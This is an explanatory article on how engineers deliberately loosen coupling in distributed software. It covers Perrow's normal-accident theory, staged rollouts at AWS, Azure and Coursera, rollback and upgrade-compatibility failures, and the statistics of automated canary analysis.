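# Staged rollouts, cells and bulkheads as deliberate decoupling in distributed software

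## Coupling, slack and why failures spread in distributed software

A large online service, such as a search engine or a payment system, is a distributed system, made up of many programs on many machines that work together over a network. This lets the service grow far beyond the capacity of one computer and survive the loss of any single machine. But the machines share code, settings and databases, so one mistake can reach all of them within seconds. Engineers therefore weaken some of these connections on purpose. They release a change to a few machines before the rest, divide a service into separate copies, limit what any one customer or component can consume, and reject requests when too many arrive. Much of the language for explaining why this should help comes from a theory of industrial accidents that the American sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984.

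### The path of one request

In a handbook chapter on its data centers, Google follows a request through an imaginary service that finds a word in Shakespeare's works. The user's device looks up the service's network address, and Google's load balancer (the system that spreads requests across machines) chooses an address according to how busy each region is. The browser connects to that address, where a program identifies the service the user wants and passes the request to a Shakespeare frontend. The frontend sends the word to a backend, which reads the data it needs from a database, and the answer returns as a web page by the same route, all within a few hundred milliseconds. At three points, a program must consult the load balancer before the request can continue, and Google says a failing load balancer "would wreak havoc."

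Google uses *server* for a program that answers requests and *machine* for the hardware it runs on, but most engineers use "server" for both. The machines that run a service make up its *fleet*. One copy of a program can rarely handle all the traffic, so the service runs many identical copies, or *replicas*. A *dependency* is anything a program needs to do its job, as the backend needs the database. *Configuration* is the settings that control how a program behaves, such as a size limit or a list of blocked addresses, which engineers can change without touching the code.

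Most large services are also divided into a *data plane*, which serves users with the configuration it has, and a *control plane*, which changes that configuration. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where one part moves packets by fixed rules and another creates and distributes the rules. In Amazon's cloud, a rented virtual machine that is already running belongs to the data plane. The control plane launches new ones, which requires finding a host with room, allocating a network interface, preparing a disk, generating credentials and applying security rules. Because it has many more components, the control plane is more likely to fail than the data plane.

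### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow built his theory on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong there. Three had happened before, and the staff could have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced readings that misled the operators, who followed their training and made matters worse.

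Perrow explains such events by two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* is his term for interactions among parts that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The updated edition of *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) gives the example of a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped from there along a shaft into the hot engine room, and the vapor exploded. No one had designed a link between the cargo and the engine, but they were close enough for one to affect the other. *Tight coupling* means there is so little time or spare capacity between parts that trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can act. The two properties vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but it is so loosely coupled that it has time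 to replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable because every part of a system can fail, including its design and its operators. Designers add backups, buffers and alarms, but now and then two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and get past these safeguards, and the operators cannot understand what is happening. In a loosely coupled system they would have time to find out, but in a tightly coupled one the failure spreads before they can, and their repairs may make it worse. Perrow thinks reorganizing the staff cannot solve the problem, because fast, tightly coupled processes call for central command, whereas only people close to the failing part can work out a strange interaction. He concludes that a tightly coupled system whose parts can interact in unforeseen ways will sooner or later have such an accident. He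 calls the accident "normal" for that reason, not because it happens often.

Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He does not count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez as true system accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. But tight coupling also makes ordinary failures worse. When one part of a dam gives way, it takes others with it in an easily understood sequence. Coupling is therefore the more useful half of the theory for people who run software, since loosening it should limit the harm from simple mistakes as well as from unusual combinations of failures.

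### The marks of tight coupling, in software

Perrow's first sign of tight coupling is that a process cannot be delayed, as with a chemical reaction that continues whether or not anyone attends to it. In software, the time limit is the deadline each caller sets for a reply. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that when an overloaded server misses this deadline, its work is wasted and the caller may resend the request, which adds to the overload. Where no user is waiting, engineers can replace a direct call between two programs with a queue. The engineer Ryan Barrett, who read Perrow with cloud outages in mind, describes this in *Can software learn from nuclear power?* as accepting delay in exchange for reliability.

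A tightly coupled process also has a fixed sequence of steps and only one way to reach its goal. The Shakespeare frontend must wait for the backend, which must wait for the database. In *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso (2013) suggest a looser design for services that send each query to a large number of servers. Once enough servers have replied, the service returns a slightly incomplete result instead of waiting for the last few.

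Slack is spare time, capacity or alternatives that let a system absorb a disturbance. Operators often keep very little of it because it costs money. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing systems research, gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests. The service can then accept 3,000 requests a second, because only 300 of them reach the database. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times its capacity.

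Finally, tightly coupled systems have few substitutes for parts that fail, and designers must build those in beforehand. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept the core cool with two pumps not designed for that purpose, one of which ran for days. Perrow considers such lucky substitutions typical of loosely coupled systems and rare in tightly coupled ones. Software allows even less improvisation than a plant does. A backend in Asia can switch to a copy of the database in another region only if engineers have already put the data there and written the code to make the switch.

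### Identical copies and instant changes

Replicas are ideal substitutes for one another when hardware fails. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, calculated that in Google's search cluster, then about 8,000 machines, memory faults alone would bring down more than one machine a week. Such faults hit scattered machines, so a few extra replicas cover them. In Google's Shakespeare example, each backend replica can answer about 100 queries a second and the expected peak is 3,470, so the service needs 35 replicas. Engineers add one because an update takes one replica out of service at a time, and another in case a machine fails during the update, for a total of 37.

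That sum relies on Google's stated assumption that two unplanned failures at once are too unlikely to matter. A software bug breaks this assumption because every replica runs the same code and so fails on the same input. Dean and Barroso warn that a single unusual request, sent to thousands of servers at once, can crash them all if it reaches untested code. Running 370 copies instead of 37 would not help. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts together.

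Changes spread through distributed software as fast as requests do. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, published a timeline of its December 5, 2025 outage. At 08:47, its engineers switched off an internal testing tool through a configuration system that updates all the company's servers at once. By 08:48, the change had reached every server. It triggered an old, undetected bug, and customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic began to see errors.

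A service that notices harm early and can quickly roll back to its previous version has a means of recovery that Perrow's plants lacked, because a melted reactor core cannot be restored. In the same outage, the engineers began to reverse the change at 09:11 and traffic had recovered by 09:12. Spreading the fault and removing it took about a minute each, and most of the 25-minute outage lay between the automated alarm at 08:50 and the start of the reversal. But a talk at @Scale, a conference series on large systems, described "contagion bugs," in which a handful of faulty program copies cause a huge outage and rolling back does not work as expected.

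### How the theory reached software engineers

In 2001, Brown and Patterson at Berkeley applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to internet services. They classed large servers as complex and "reasonably-tightly-coupled," so they expected normal accidents and urged designers to shift effort from preventing failures to recovering from them.

The ideas reached working programmers mainly through *Release It!*, a 2007 guide by the software engineer Michael Nygard to building programs that survive real use. Nygard came to Perrow's work through *Inviting Disaster*, James Chiles's book on technological accidents. In a blog post that September, he said Chiles's book had influenced him while he wrote *Release It!* and that he had only just opened Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, one of Chiles's sources. *Release It!, 2nd Edition* (Nygard, 2018) still uses Chiles's image of a crack in a steel plate,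 which spreads faster and faster until the metal bursts, to explain how systems fail.

The 2007 post applies Perrow's terms directly to software. Nygard wrote that any two programs that share a server or a database are linked, whether or not anyone thinks of them as connected. Feedback loops can be just as hard to see. If a new release uses slightly more processor time per transaction, tasks on the server may start to compete for the processor. Tasks then have to wait, the machine spends more effort switching between them, and the waiting grows. He concluded that ordinary web systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and that normal accidents will therefore determine a service's uptime more than the failure rates of individual parts will. Nygard offered no count of outages to support this conclusion, which he inferred from Perrow's definitions after reading the opening pages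 of the book.

The book's lasting practical contribution was to name the ways failures spread and the devices that stop them. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits it with popularizing the circuit breaker, client code that temporarily stops calling a failing dependency. Educative's *Antipatterns*, a course chapter that also draws on Chiles, describes the kind of spread such devices are meant to interrupt. When one component fails, its load moves to its peers and its callers have to wait, which makes the next failure more likely. In the Shakespeare service, losing ten of the 37 copies at peak would leave each remaining copy with about 129 queries a second, when each has capacity for 100.

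### Time, space and spare capacity

Engineers loosen coupling for three reasons. One is to slow the spread of a change. In a staged rollout, they release a new version to successively larger parts of the fleet and check for harm between steps. This gives them time to react that they would not have if the version reached the whole fleet at once.

Another aim is to limit a fault's blast radius, the share of users or machines it harms. AWS's *fault tolerance and fault isolation* describes modules as "fault containers." A cell is one such container, a complete and independent copy of a service that handles only some of the service's customers. A bulkhead similarly contains faults within a single program by limiting how much of a shared resource one dependency or customer can use.

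The remaining aim is to have spare capacity running before anything breaks. AWS's *reducing control plane dependencies in us east 1* advises customers to pay for extra machines in advance, because launching replacements during a failure relies on the control plane, which may have failed too. Spare capacity and separation come out of the same budget. When Google spreads the Shakespeare backends over four regions, each region needs its own spares, and the total rises from 37 copies to 43. The total would be 44, but the designers gave South America one spare instead of two and accepted some risk of slower answers there.

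### Does loosening make a system simpler?

Each of these measures is itself software, with its own settings and bugs. Perrow held that added safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, and that many others make a system simpler. Their best example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. They also argue that tight coupling contributes to interactive complexity, so loosening the coupling reduces the complexity too.

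Perrow (2011) later came close to this view about software, arguing in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* that building programs from separate modules keeps errors from cascading. He cited research in which a redesign of the Mozilla browser made it more modular than a Linux system. The researchers measured how far a change in one component affects others, which is quite different from measuring outages.

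Marianne Bellotti, in an excerpt from *Kill It with Fire* published by the Recurse Center, describes a tradeoff instead. Three services that share one database are tightly coupled, since any of them can slow it down or alter data the others need. Giving each its own database removes that problem, but someone then has to keep three sets of data consistent. She writes that loosening coupling usually adds a layer, and simplifying usually means sharing more. Her view may differ from the air traffic example because aircraft in different sectors seldom need to interact, so little has to replace the link that the boundary removes. The three services still need the same data, so new software has to do what the shared database did.

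A protection is therefore worth adding only if the coupling it removes outweighs the complexity it adds. In *Stability Patterns*, a chapter on protective devices published by O'Reilly, Nygard warns against assuming that a system with more of them is better. The balance is hard to judge from experience because, as the engineer Lorin Hochstein argues in *You’ll never see attrition referenced in an RCA*, automation that removes a familiar kind of failure introduces new kinds that occur much less often. A team may have fewer small outages for years before it has a large one that the protection made possible.

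## Staged rollouts: how a change moves through a fleet

New program versions and configuration changes trigger most incidents at Google, according to the company's *Canarying Releases*. Tests catch many faults before release, but no test environment exactly matches production, so some faults appear only once customers use the new version. A staged rollout exposes only a few customers to these faults at first.

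### From merge to the first machine

AWS (2021) described how it releases software in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. The submission reprints *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, a 2020 article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori. A colleague must review each change before the developer merges it into the team's shared code. Merging starts the release, and nobody needs to approve the change again. A *pipeline*, software that takes each change through a fixed series of steps, then builds the program and installs it in a series of test environments.

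The early environments, alpha and beta, test whether the program works as intended. The next, gamma, is as similar as possible to production (the systems that serve customers), with the same alarms and installation method. The pipeline first installs the new version on one gamma machine, leaving the old version on the rest, to check that the two can work together. Some teams add another environment, zeta, where the new code calls the production versions of all the services it depends on.

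Test requests are usually artificial, but engineers can make a test more realistic with *shadow traffic*, a copy of real requests whose results never reach customers. In *Amazon Profiler and AWS CodeGuru Profiler*, AWS engineer lambrospetrou recalls copying production traffic into gamma so that the team could experiment on the same data customers were sending.

Coursera, an online education company, tests new versions inside production. *Preproduction Deploys* (Carroll, Anand and Guo, 2021) defines *deploying* a version as installing it and *releasing* it as sending it customers' requests. Coursera deploys each new version next to the live one and sends it only test requests, which use a daily copy of the databases without the sensitive data. The version must pass automated tests of more than 400 user tasks before release. In one week of May 2021, Coursera's engineers deployed 113 new versions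 of its internal services and released 97.

### Region by region

When Liguori wrote the article, AWS had 24 regions, each divided into *Availability Zones*, which are separate groups of data centers. Updating the zones one at a time would have been safest but could have taken weeks. The article's sample pipeline groups the regions into waves.

| Stage | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
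|---|---|---|
| Start of every wave | One machine per region or zone, with at most about 10% of its requests | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One region with little traffic, a zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One busy region, a zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three regions in parallel | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 4 | Up to 12 regions in parallel | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

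These minimum waits add up to little more than a day. Extra waits between zones, and a rule against starting at night or on weekends, help stretch a typical rollout to four or five business days. The rule exists because engineers respond more slowly outside working hours. The pipeline also holds back a change if the service is already having problems.

Nobody watches most of these deployments. Software monitors an alarm that combines error rates, response times and measures such as memory use. If the alarm goes off, the software starts reinstalling the previous version, often before the engineer on call has begun to investigate. The alarm also covers the team's other services, since a fault in one may show up first in another. A single updated machine handles too few requests to affect the overall figures, so the pipeline tracks that machine's errors separately.

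Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes a similar process for Azure, the company's cloud platform. Changes start in two complete "canary regions," which host some of Microsoft's own services and a small set of invited customers. Changes that pass there enter a pilot phase on a wider variety of hardware, then spread region by region. Central policies, not developers, determine how long changes wait between stages. Microsoft's *Safe deployment practices* describes a different scheme, in which a large team releases to "rings" of users. Employees get the change first, followed by customers who use many parts of the product, then larger groups until everyone has it.

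### Canary, rolling and blue-green deployments

A *canary* is the small part of the fleet or traffic that receives a change first, while people or software watch it for harm. The single machine at the start of each AWS wave is a canary. In a *rolling deployment*, engineers replace the old version batch by batch on the existing fleet. AWS typically replaces at most a third of a region's machines at once. It can do this because each service already has enough spare capacity to survive the loss of a zone. A *blue-green deployment* needs two complete sets of machines, blue running the old version and green running the new. Engineers move traffic from blue to green, usually in steps.

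Most pipelines combine these methods. AWS follows its canary with a rolling deployment. Coursera sends 1% or 10% of traffic to a canary for some minutes, then gradually shifts the rest, as in a blue-green deployment.

The choice between rolling and blue-green matters most when a release goes wrong. With blue-green, the old version is still running, so engineers can undo the release by redirecting traffic. Coursera usually keeps the old version for some hours for this reason. A rolling deployment needs less capacity, but engineers have to reinstall the old version to undo it, according to AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS*. Some AWS teams therefore update as little as 5% of their machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time.

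### How much harm staging avoids

A simple formula estimates how much harm a faulty release does. Suppose it runs on a fraction f₁ of the fleet for a time t₁, then on f₂ for t₂, and so on until engineers remove it:

exposure ≈ f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + … + fₙtₙ

Exposure to a faulty change is measured in fleet-hours. One fleet-hour is the whole fleet running the faulty version for one hour. If engineers catch a fault after 30 minutes at 1% of the fleet, the exposure is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 fleet-hours. If the change had gone everywhere at once, the exposure would have been 0.5 fleet-hours, a hundred times as much. Multiplying the exposure by the share of requests that fail gives the damage. In Google's example, a bug that breaks 20% of requests on a canary with 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%.

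The saving disappears if the early stages miss the fault. Suppose a change spends an hour at 1% and an hour at 10%, and engineers notice the problem only 30 minutes after it has reached everyone. The exposure is then 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.61 fleet-hours, compared with 0.5 if they had skipped the stages.

Google warns that its model is very simple. The model assumes, for example, that engineers detect a fault equally fast with or without a canary, which is unlikely for a rare fault. A service might handle 1,000 requests a second and have a bug that breaks one request in 10,000, with an alarm that goes off after ten failures. The alarm would go off after 100 seconds if the whole fleet had the bug, but after almost three hours if only 1% did. Ten requests would have failed by then in either case, so the canary would reduce only the harm done after the alarm, while someone investigates or the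 rollback runs.

### Choosing the stages and the waits

*Bake time* is the wait at one stage before a change may go on to the next. The engineer Marc Brooker (2022) points out that staging depends on most problems showing up soon enough for a reasonable wait to catch them. If a rollout has five stages an hour apart, a program that leaks memory and crashes after six hours will be on every machine before the first crash. AWS counts requests as well as hours, and may require, say, 100 calls to a particular function before a change moves on. Microsoft considers 24 hours enough for most faults, provided they include the service's busiest period, which on Azure may be the morning for office workers and the evening for gamers.

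AWS and Microsoft give opposite advice on how waits should change during a rollout. AWS makes the early waits longest and shortens later ones as confidence grows. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises longer waits for each new group, to allow for different time zones and habits. The better choice depends on the kind of fault. A long wait at the first stage works best for faults that only need time to develop, because few users are exposed to them there, but it won't reveal faults that need a kind of user the early stages lack.

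The first stage therefore has to resemble the rest of the fleet, which conflicts with the goal of limiting damage. Starting in a quiet region limits the damage, but customers there may never use some of the new code, and faults that appear only under heavy load will stay hidden. AWS addresses this by deploying to a busy region second. Microsoft's first ring is its employees, who tolerate bugs well but do not use a product as customers do, so the next ring consists of customers who use many of the product's features.

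The order of the stages also has to protect the system's backups. Customers often run copies of a program in several zones so that one can take over if another fails. AWS's *Implement change* says that one of the company's most important rules is never to touch several zones of a region at the same time. Azure similarly updates a region before updating the partner region that holds copies of its data. If a release destroys one copy, the other is still on the old version.

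### Old and new versions side by side

During a rollout, some machines run the old version and some the new, and they exchange messages and read each other's files. A change that is harmless on its own can still fail in this mixture. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of two servers that signal each other every five seconds to show they are running. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers on the old version will treat the updated ones as failed and close the connection.

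*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 failures that occurred only because of an upgrade, excluding ordinary bugs in the new version. The cases came from the public bug reports of eight open-source systems, with 82 from the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. In about two thirds of the cases, one version could not read or correctly interpret the other's data. Most of the rest arose when the upgrade procedure interfered with normal operation.

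These failures were unusually severe. They affected all or most users in 67% of cases, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general, and brought down the whole cluster in 28%. Developers had found only 37% of them before release. But upgrade failures are rare, making up just 7 of 198 failures in an earlier random sample. The selection may also exaggerate their severity, because operators who solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it. And 57% of the failures also occur when operators stop the whole system and restart it on the new version, so staged rollouts are not responsible for all of them.

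The remaining 43% need a rolling upgrade, and some of them violate the exposure formula's assumption that only the updated machines do harm. In one Cassandra upgrade, the new machines sent out status messages in a new format. Every machine still on the old version tried to act on them, hit an error and got stuck. The whole cluster stopped working, although only part of it had the new version.

Better testing could catch many such failures. None of the 123 needed more than three machines to reproduce, and almost 90% did not depend on timing. But standard tests run one version at a time. In *Upgrade failures in distributed systems*, a talk on the study, asatarin (2022) argues that tests should keep both versions running together for as long as possible, because a longer overlap is more likely to expose a bug. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that runs existing tests during an upgrade, and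 it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) found 15 more data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and HBase. Six of them crash the cluster, and four lose or corrupt data.

### Two-phase deployment

AWS handles incompatible changes by splitting them into two releases. Suppose a service stores its data as XML and its engineers want to switch to JSON. If they switched in one release, the updated servers would write JSON that servers still running the old version could not read. In the *Prepare* phase, they release a version that can read both formats but still writes XML. Once every server has that version, they release another that writes JSON, in the *Activate* phase. Every server can therefore read what the others write throughout both releases.

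The method depends on every server completing the Prepare phase. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines have the new version, so AWS engineers check every machine. They then wait, usually for a few days, before activating the change, because afterward they can roll back only to the Prepare version. The original version cannot read the JSON that has accumulated since activation. The service must also still be able to read XML until a separate program has rewritten all the old data.

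The new reading code goes untested during the few days between the phases, since no JSON exists yet. This is a weakness because a rollback from the Activate phase relies on that code. In 24 of the cases Zhang and colleagues studied, developers had written code to read the other version's format, but the code was faulty. Only a test that writes the new format and then rolls back to the Prepare version will reveal such a mistake.

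### When rollback fails

A rollback restores the old program but does not undo the new version's changes to data. If the new version has started to compress files, the old one cannot read them. Zhang and colleagues found a Cassandra upgrade in which the new version wrote to its log and then failed to start. The old version crashed trying to read that log, so operators could not run either version. At Dropbox in 2014, an upgrade destroyed data, and the company took around two days to restore the site fully.

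AWS therefore tests rollbacks as well as deployments. In a test environment, its engineers install a change on half the machines, then on all of them, and then remove it in the same way, with realistic traffic throughout. They learned to make test environments closely resemble production after two of them missed faults that later appeared there. One had a single server for each service, and the other updated all its servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran together. The team behind Amazon's database DynamoDB also tests a rollback before each deployment, because a system that has been upgraded and rolled back may differ from its original state, according to a passage from the team's paper quoted by Willison (2022).

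If engineers cannot roll back a change, they have to repair the new version while customers are using it, often in a hurry. On February 29, 2012, a leap-day bug took down Azure. Microsoft's engineers released an upgrade to fix it, but the upgrade was incompatible with a network component and caused a second outage that lasted three hours.

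## Canary analysis: deciding whether a new version is worse

A staged rollout limits harm only if someone notices the fault while few machines have the new version. Canary analysis means deciding from measurements whether a canary is doing worse than the version it would replace. Engineers choose what to measure and which unchanged machines to compare the canary with. The rollout then continues, pauses or rolls back depending on the result. In conference slides, Netflix (2015) said it wanted software to make this decision because it ran more than 700 services, too many for people to watch, and because people are inconsistent when they judge graphs by eye.

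### What to measure

Google advises engineers to rank metrics by how well they reveal problems that users would notice, and to use no more than about a dozen. For a web service, the best are usually the share of requests that fail and the time a response takes. Processor use is a weaker metric because a new version can use more of it without harming users. A "page not found" error may mean that the server has lost a page, or only that someone posted a mistyped link on a popular forum, so engineers can leave these errors out of the comparison and have a separate program check that a known page still loads.

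Each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. If 12 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version will set off at least one alarm 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe the system Google built for these decisions in *Canary Analysis Service*. They write that good health metrics are surprisingly rare, and they found that a few strong ones usually work much better than using everything a program reports. The metrics also have to come from the component that is changing, not from the service as a whole.

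### The control group

The simplest check compares the canary with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 1%. Suppose a service normally fails 0.1% of requests. A canary that fails 0.8% passes, even though that is eight times the normal rate. If a problem in a shared database makes every machine fail 1.5% of requests, the same limit stops a harmless release.

A *control group*, a set of machines that run the old version at the same time, avoids both mistakes. The database trouble raises errors in both groups, and evening peaks and quiet weekends also affect both, so the difference between them still reflects the new version. Google considers it risky to compare the same machines before and after a release instead, because any other change in the meantime will look like an effect of the release.

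The control should differ from the canary only in its version. A newly started program may have empty caches and has had no time to leak memory, so comparing it with programs that have run for weeks can make the new version look better or worse than it is. Netflix's slides show a service with 88 servers on the old version, 6 on the new one and a separate control group of 6. Kayenta, a later tool that Netflix developed with Google, compares the canary with a freshly deployed copy of the old version, according to *Google Taps Netflix for Open Source Canary Analysis*.

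A control group can also hide a fault. If the canary overloads a database that both groups use, both perform worse and the difference between them shrinks. Fixed limits are therefore still useful as a second check for severe failures, though neither method can detect a fault that no metric records.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Two groups running identical software will rarely have exactly the same error rate. A statistical test asks whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Its *significance level* is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and its *power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For error rates p₁ in the control and p₂ in the canary, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

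n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a rise in errors from 0.1% to 0.2%, each group needs about 23,500 requests. Even then, the test will miss one such rise in five.

The wait depends on how much traffic the canary receives. The table compares a small service that handles 10 requests a second with a large one that handles 100,000. Each sends 1% of its traffic to the canary.

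| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests needed in each group | Wait on the small service | Wait on the large service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 6 months | 27 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 65 hours | 24 seconds |
| 1% | 1,060 | 3 hours | 1 second |

The small service's canary gets one request every ten seconds, so an hour-long stage at 1% would catch only a severe fault. Its engineers could send 10% of traffic to the canary, which would cut the 65 hours to 6.5 but expose ten times as many users. Using all the remaining traffic as the control would reduce the requests the canary needs from 23,500 to about 15,700 without exposing more users. These figures are optimistic because the formula treats each request as independent. Real failures often come in clusters, as when one user keeps retrying, and clustered requests provide less information than the same number of independent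 ones.

### Two early automated judges

At Google, the tool that installs a change sends the Canary Analysis Service (CAS) a request identifying the canary and control machines to compare. CAS needs at least five minutes of data. It runs a series of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and one failed check fails the whole evaluation. It can also compare the backends that serve the canary with those that serve the control, since a bad frontend may harm its backends. CAS returns only a pass or fail, with no confidence score, so that each team's release tool does not need its own rule for interpreting one. By 2018, CAS was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

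Google and Netflix released Kayenta as open-source software. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes it as an evolution of Netflix's internal system. The manual for Spinnaker, the release software that includes Kayenta, sets out the default rules in *How canary judgment works*. For each metric, Kayenta applies the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements without assuming that they follow a bell curve. It flags a metric only if the test shows a difference at 98% confidence and the difference is not trivially small. The canary's score is the share of metrics that pass, weighted by their importance, so 9 passes out of 10 equally important metrics give 90%. A bad enough result on a metric marked as critical sets the score to zero. The team chooses two thresholds that divide the scores into pass, marginal and fail.

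A pass from such a judge may mean only that the data were too noisy to show harm. In one of Spinnaker's examples, responses take 23% longer on the canary, above the team's limit of 20%. The canary still passes because the measurements vary so much that Kayenta cannot rule out chance.

### Checking early without more false alarms

The Mann-Whitney test and others like it guarantee their false-alarm rate only when they are run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Engineers who want to stop a bad release quickly are tempted to rerun the test every few minutes and stop at the first bad result. Because random variation makes the canary look worse at some moments and better at others, this repeated checking is likely to raise a false alarm even when the new version is no worse.

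Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix were using Kayenta in this way. To measure the effect, they simulated 100 canary tests of two identical versions, testing at the 5% level after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 runs, and another standard test, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, did so in 64. Less frequent checks cause fewer false alarms. In a 14-day product experiment in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), an AI analyst proposed checking the data daily, which raised the false-alarm rate to 17%.

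Netflix's solution is a *sequential test*, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level, however often anyone looks. Take the time a film needs to start after a viewer presses play. For each version, the test estimates what share of starts take less than one second, less than two, and so on, and draws a margin of error around the whole curve. It raises an alarm once the margins of the two versions no longer overlap somewhere. An ordinary margin for n measurements, with false-alarm probability α, is

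√[ln(2/α) ÷ 2n]

The sequential test replaces it with a margin that holds for every n at once:

0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) ÷ n]

With 10,000 measurements and α = 5%, the ordinary margin is 1.4 percentage points and the sequential margin is 2.8. Because the sequential test lets engineers look at the results at any time, it needs about four times as much data to reach the same precision. It raised no false alarms in the simulation. The test also ends if the margins become narrow enough to show that any difference is too small to matter, so a good release does not have to wait forever.

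Comparing whole curves catches faults that an average would hide. A new version might leave the average start time unchanged but make the slowest starts much slower. Those slow starts affect the viewers with the worst connections, who are already the most likely to leave.

In a real canary test at Netflix, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the sequential test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another, it detected slower starts after 65 seconds. The company's existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix chose to publish these two successes, and both tests had plenty of data. The method for counting events assumes that they arrive at a steady underlying rate, and this assumption becomes doubtful when a rarely used device needs a long test.

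Canary analysis also has difficulty with slow faults such as memory leaks. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) gives a method for estimating how many devices in a test would have crashed by now if all of them had the new version. Engineers can watch this estimate continuously without raising the false alarm rate. In a real canary test that split devices evenly between versions, the method detected extra out-of-memory crashes almost immediately. It cannot detect a leak before any device has crashed, so canaries still need bake time.

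### Which of many rollouts caused the fault

Google recommends running one canary at a time, so that a second change does not confuse the comparison. Microsoft cannot do this on Azure, where teams start more than 300 rollouts a day and about 45% of machine clusters receive several in one day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to work out which rollout, if any, caused a rise in errors.

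Gandalf first sorts raw error messages into types of fault and forecasts the normal number of each from the previous 30 days. It treats a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast as an anomaly. Gandalf then compares the time of each fault with the times of recent updates on the same machine. A fault counts as a vote against every component updated before it, with the most weight on updates within the previous hour. It counts as a veto in favor of every component updated after it, because an update cannot cause an earlier fault. The vetoes help keep Gandalf from blaming components for faults that were already happening, such as those from defective hardware.

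Timing alone would leave many possible causes, so Gandalf also checks where the faults occur. Suppose 100 machines show the same fault. If 90 of them recently received a new network program and 30 received a new disk driver, the driver is an unlikely cause. Gandalf drops any component whose update reached less than 80% of the affected machines, and it gives rollouts less weight as they age. It then picks the remaining component with the highest score. A classifier trained on past cases decides whether to stop the rollout, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects.

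A fast version of this analysis takes about five minutes but considers only faults within an hour of an update. A slower version covers 30 days. It caught a network update that began causing crashes a day after installation, while many other rollouts were under way on the same machines. But Gandalf can still misidentify the cause when a fault appears long after the update. One faulty update deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble. When a customer's later update tried to use the folder, Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update.

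Li and colleagues report Gandalf's *precision*, the share of its alarms that were right, and its *recall*, the share of real faults it caught. For data-plane rollouts over eight months of 2018, precision was 92.4% and recall was 100%, but that recall figure means only that no bad rollout caused a high-severity outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller faults. For the control plane, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall over more than 1,200 regional deployments. Gandalf raised 39 alarms there, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, which is a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The published 99.8% matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, which is much easier to keep high when most deployments are harmless.

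### How false alarms weaken a check

Because most changes are harmless, even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and a check catches 80% of those but also stops 5% of the good ones. It will raise 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so an engineer who assumes an alarm is false will be right about six times out of seven.

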